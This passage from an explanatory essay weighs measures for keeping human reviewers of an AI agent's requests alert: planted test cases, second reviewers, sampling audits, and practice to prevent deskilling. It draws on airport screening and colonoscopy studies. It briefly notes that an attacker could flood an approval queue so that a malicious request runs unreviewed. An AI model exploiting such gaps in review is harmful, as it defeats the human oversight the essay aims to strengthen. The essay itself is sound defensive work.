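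False alarms need counting as well. The cabin screeners' false alarm rates on bags with no planted image ranged from 0% to 19%, so some of the high scores may have belonged to people who flagged bags too readily. An office can easily measure its reviewers' false alarms because almost all real requests are harmless.

If a planted test case looks fake, reviewers can catch it without using the skill it is meant to test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge 600 images from an airport's system, and about a third looked artificial or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that threats at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to catch (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). But they estimate that removing this flaw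 would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A fake supplier request should be easier to make convincing than a fake X-ray. But it has to be harmless, so the software must never carry it out and must reveal the test before the clerk phones a real supplier about an account that doesn't exist.

### How staff react to being tested

Little is known about how screeners feel about being tested. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that tests can improve motivation because real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get no feedback. They base this on general research about feedback at work, and neither of their studies reports whether screeners welcome or resent the tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions an experiment in which people found more targets while a camera recorded them, but people can work harder under observation and still dislike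 it.

An accounts clerk, unlike an airport screener, didn't take a job in which inspection is the main task, and she may see a fake invoice from her employer as a trap. Workers who don't want their AI use watched might respond by moving to a personal tool. It would be sensible to tell staff that tests exist, show them their results immediately, and, when many people miss the same case, look first for faults in the request. A single miss is too little evidence to justify discipline, since even a reviewer who catches 80% of cases misses one in five.

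### Volume, breaks and second reviewers

The time a proper review takes limits how many requests the clerk can handle each day. If each request takes 33 seconds, as it did with the ledger in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the clerk can review about 36 in twenty minutes a day. The firm has to decide what happens to requests over that limit. If they run automatically, an attacker can flood the queue so that a malicious request runs without review. Holding them until the next day delays the work but ensures that they are reviewed before they run.

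*Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds that research on how long people can work without a break often appears contradictory, perhaps because the jobs differ. People who monitor a radar screen detect less as time passes, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly improved over a session. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the doctor has finished with it, whereas a radar signal disappears. Confirmation prompts could work more like mammograms if they waited in a queue until the clerk chose to answer them. That might help her more than a compulsory break, although nobody in these studies tested it on approvals.

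A second reviewer helps only if she notices different things. If two people each catch half of the harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If they catch the same half because the other half looks fine to everyone, the second reviewer adds nothing. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps when targets are rare, and warns that the cost may be prohibitive. Each person may also rely on the other to look, as some nurses did when they confirmed a colleague's high-risk drug without checking it. It is better to give the second person a separate source, such as the supplier's phone number, than a copy of the same screen.

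Checking a sample of approved actions afterwards takes less work and makes nobody wait. It works well for common errors. If a tenth of an AI's recommendations are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about ten errors, enough to estimate roughly how many the reviewers missed. But a sample can easily miss rare errors. The clerk answers about 10,000 requests a year, five of them harmful, so a random 5% sample has only a 23% chance of including any of the five.

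The firm could instead have her pick the most suspicious request of the day for a closer check. In one visual-search experiment, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones when they had to choose the item that looked most like the target. The problem returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Airport security couldn't use the first version because someone would have to open a bag after every scan, but an accounts department could, since checking a request takes only a five-minute phone call.

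### Loss of skill

A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer recognise an unusual one. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopies in Poland. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises Budzyń and colleagues' study of four centres that began using an AI system to highlight possible growths but continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

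The drop was probably more than chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the patients differed before and after. But one of those differences makes the result more worrying, since the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas and so should have raised the detection rate.

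A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but showed no significant change after it was removed.

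Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the Polish one. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill in medicine, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves call their work hypothesis-generating.

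*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that doctors may simply have shifted their effort. If the AI watches for growths, the doctor can concentrate on examining the whole bowel. This is harmless, it argues, as long as people keep the skills they need when the AI fails or misleads them. That condition is hard to meet for someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors, because the skill she stops practising is often the one she needs to judge its work.

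Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of how people perform with and without it. Clerks could rotate between reviewing the agent's work and doing the work themselves. If the agent saves a clerk two hours a day, working without it one day a fortnight adds an average of twelve minutes of work a day. Neither colonoscopy study measured how well doctors rejected the AI's mistakes, so we can only guess that this practice would make clerks better reviewers.

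### When the cost is justified

These measures bring back some of the friction that employers removed by cutting prompts, and workers who find it excessive may look for a way around it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust in the system.

Whether a forcing step is worthwhile depends on which actions require it. Suppose the step takes 30 seconds, which costs 12.5 pence of the clerk's time, and raises her catch rate by 19 percentage points, as it did for errors in Buçinca's experiment. If it applies only to changes of bank details, where one request in fifty is harmful and £2,000 is at stake, it is worth £7.60 to the firm each time. If it applies to all forty daily requests, where one in 2,000 is harmful and the loss is the same, it is worth 19 pence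 each time, which barely covers the clerk's time, even before counting her irritation. If the worst outcome is a £20 mistake, at the same rate of harm, it is worth a fifth of a penny.

Measures that keep reviewers attentive and competent are easiest to justify for payments, permanent deletions, sending confidential data outside the firm, and decisions that seriously affect a person. They are rarely needed for an action that someone can notice and reverse the next morning.

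If the clerk gets one request about bank details a day, the forcing step would take about a minute, the phone call five minutes, and a weekly test a few seconds a day on average. The total is about six minutes a day, compared with twenty for reading forty prompts. The fortnightly day without the agent would add another twelve, using up most of the time saved. It also has the weakest evidence, so a firm that doesn't have time for every measure should probably try a shorter practice session first and use planted cases to check whether her catch rate falls.
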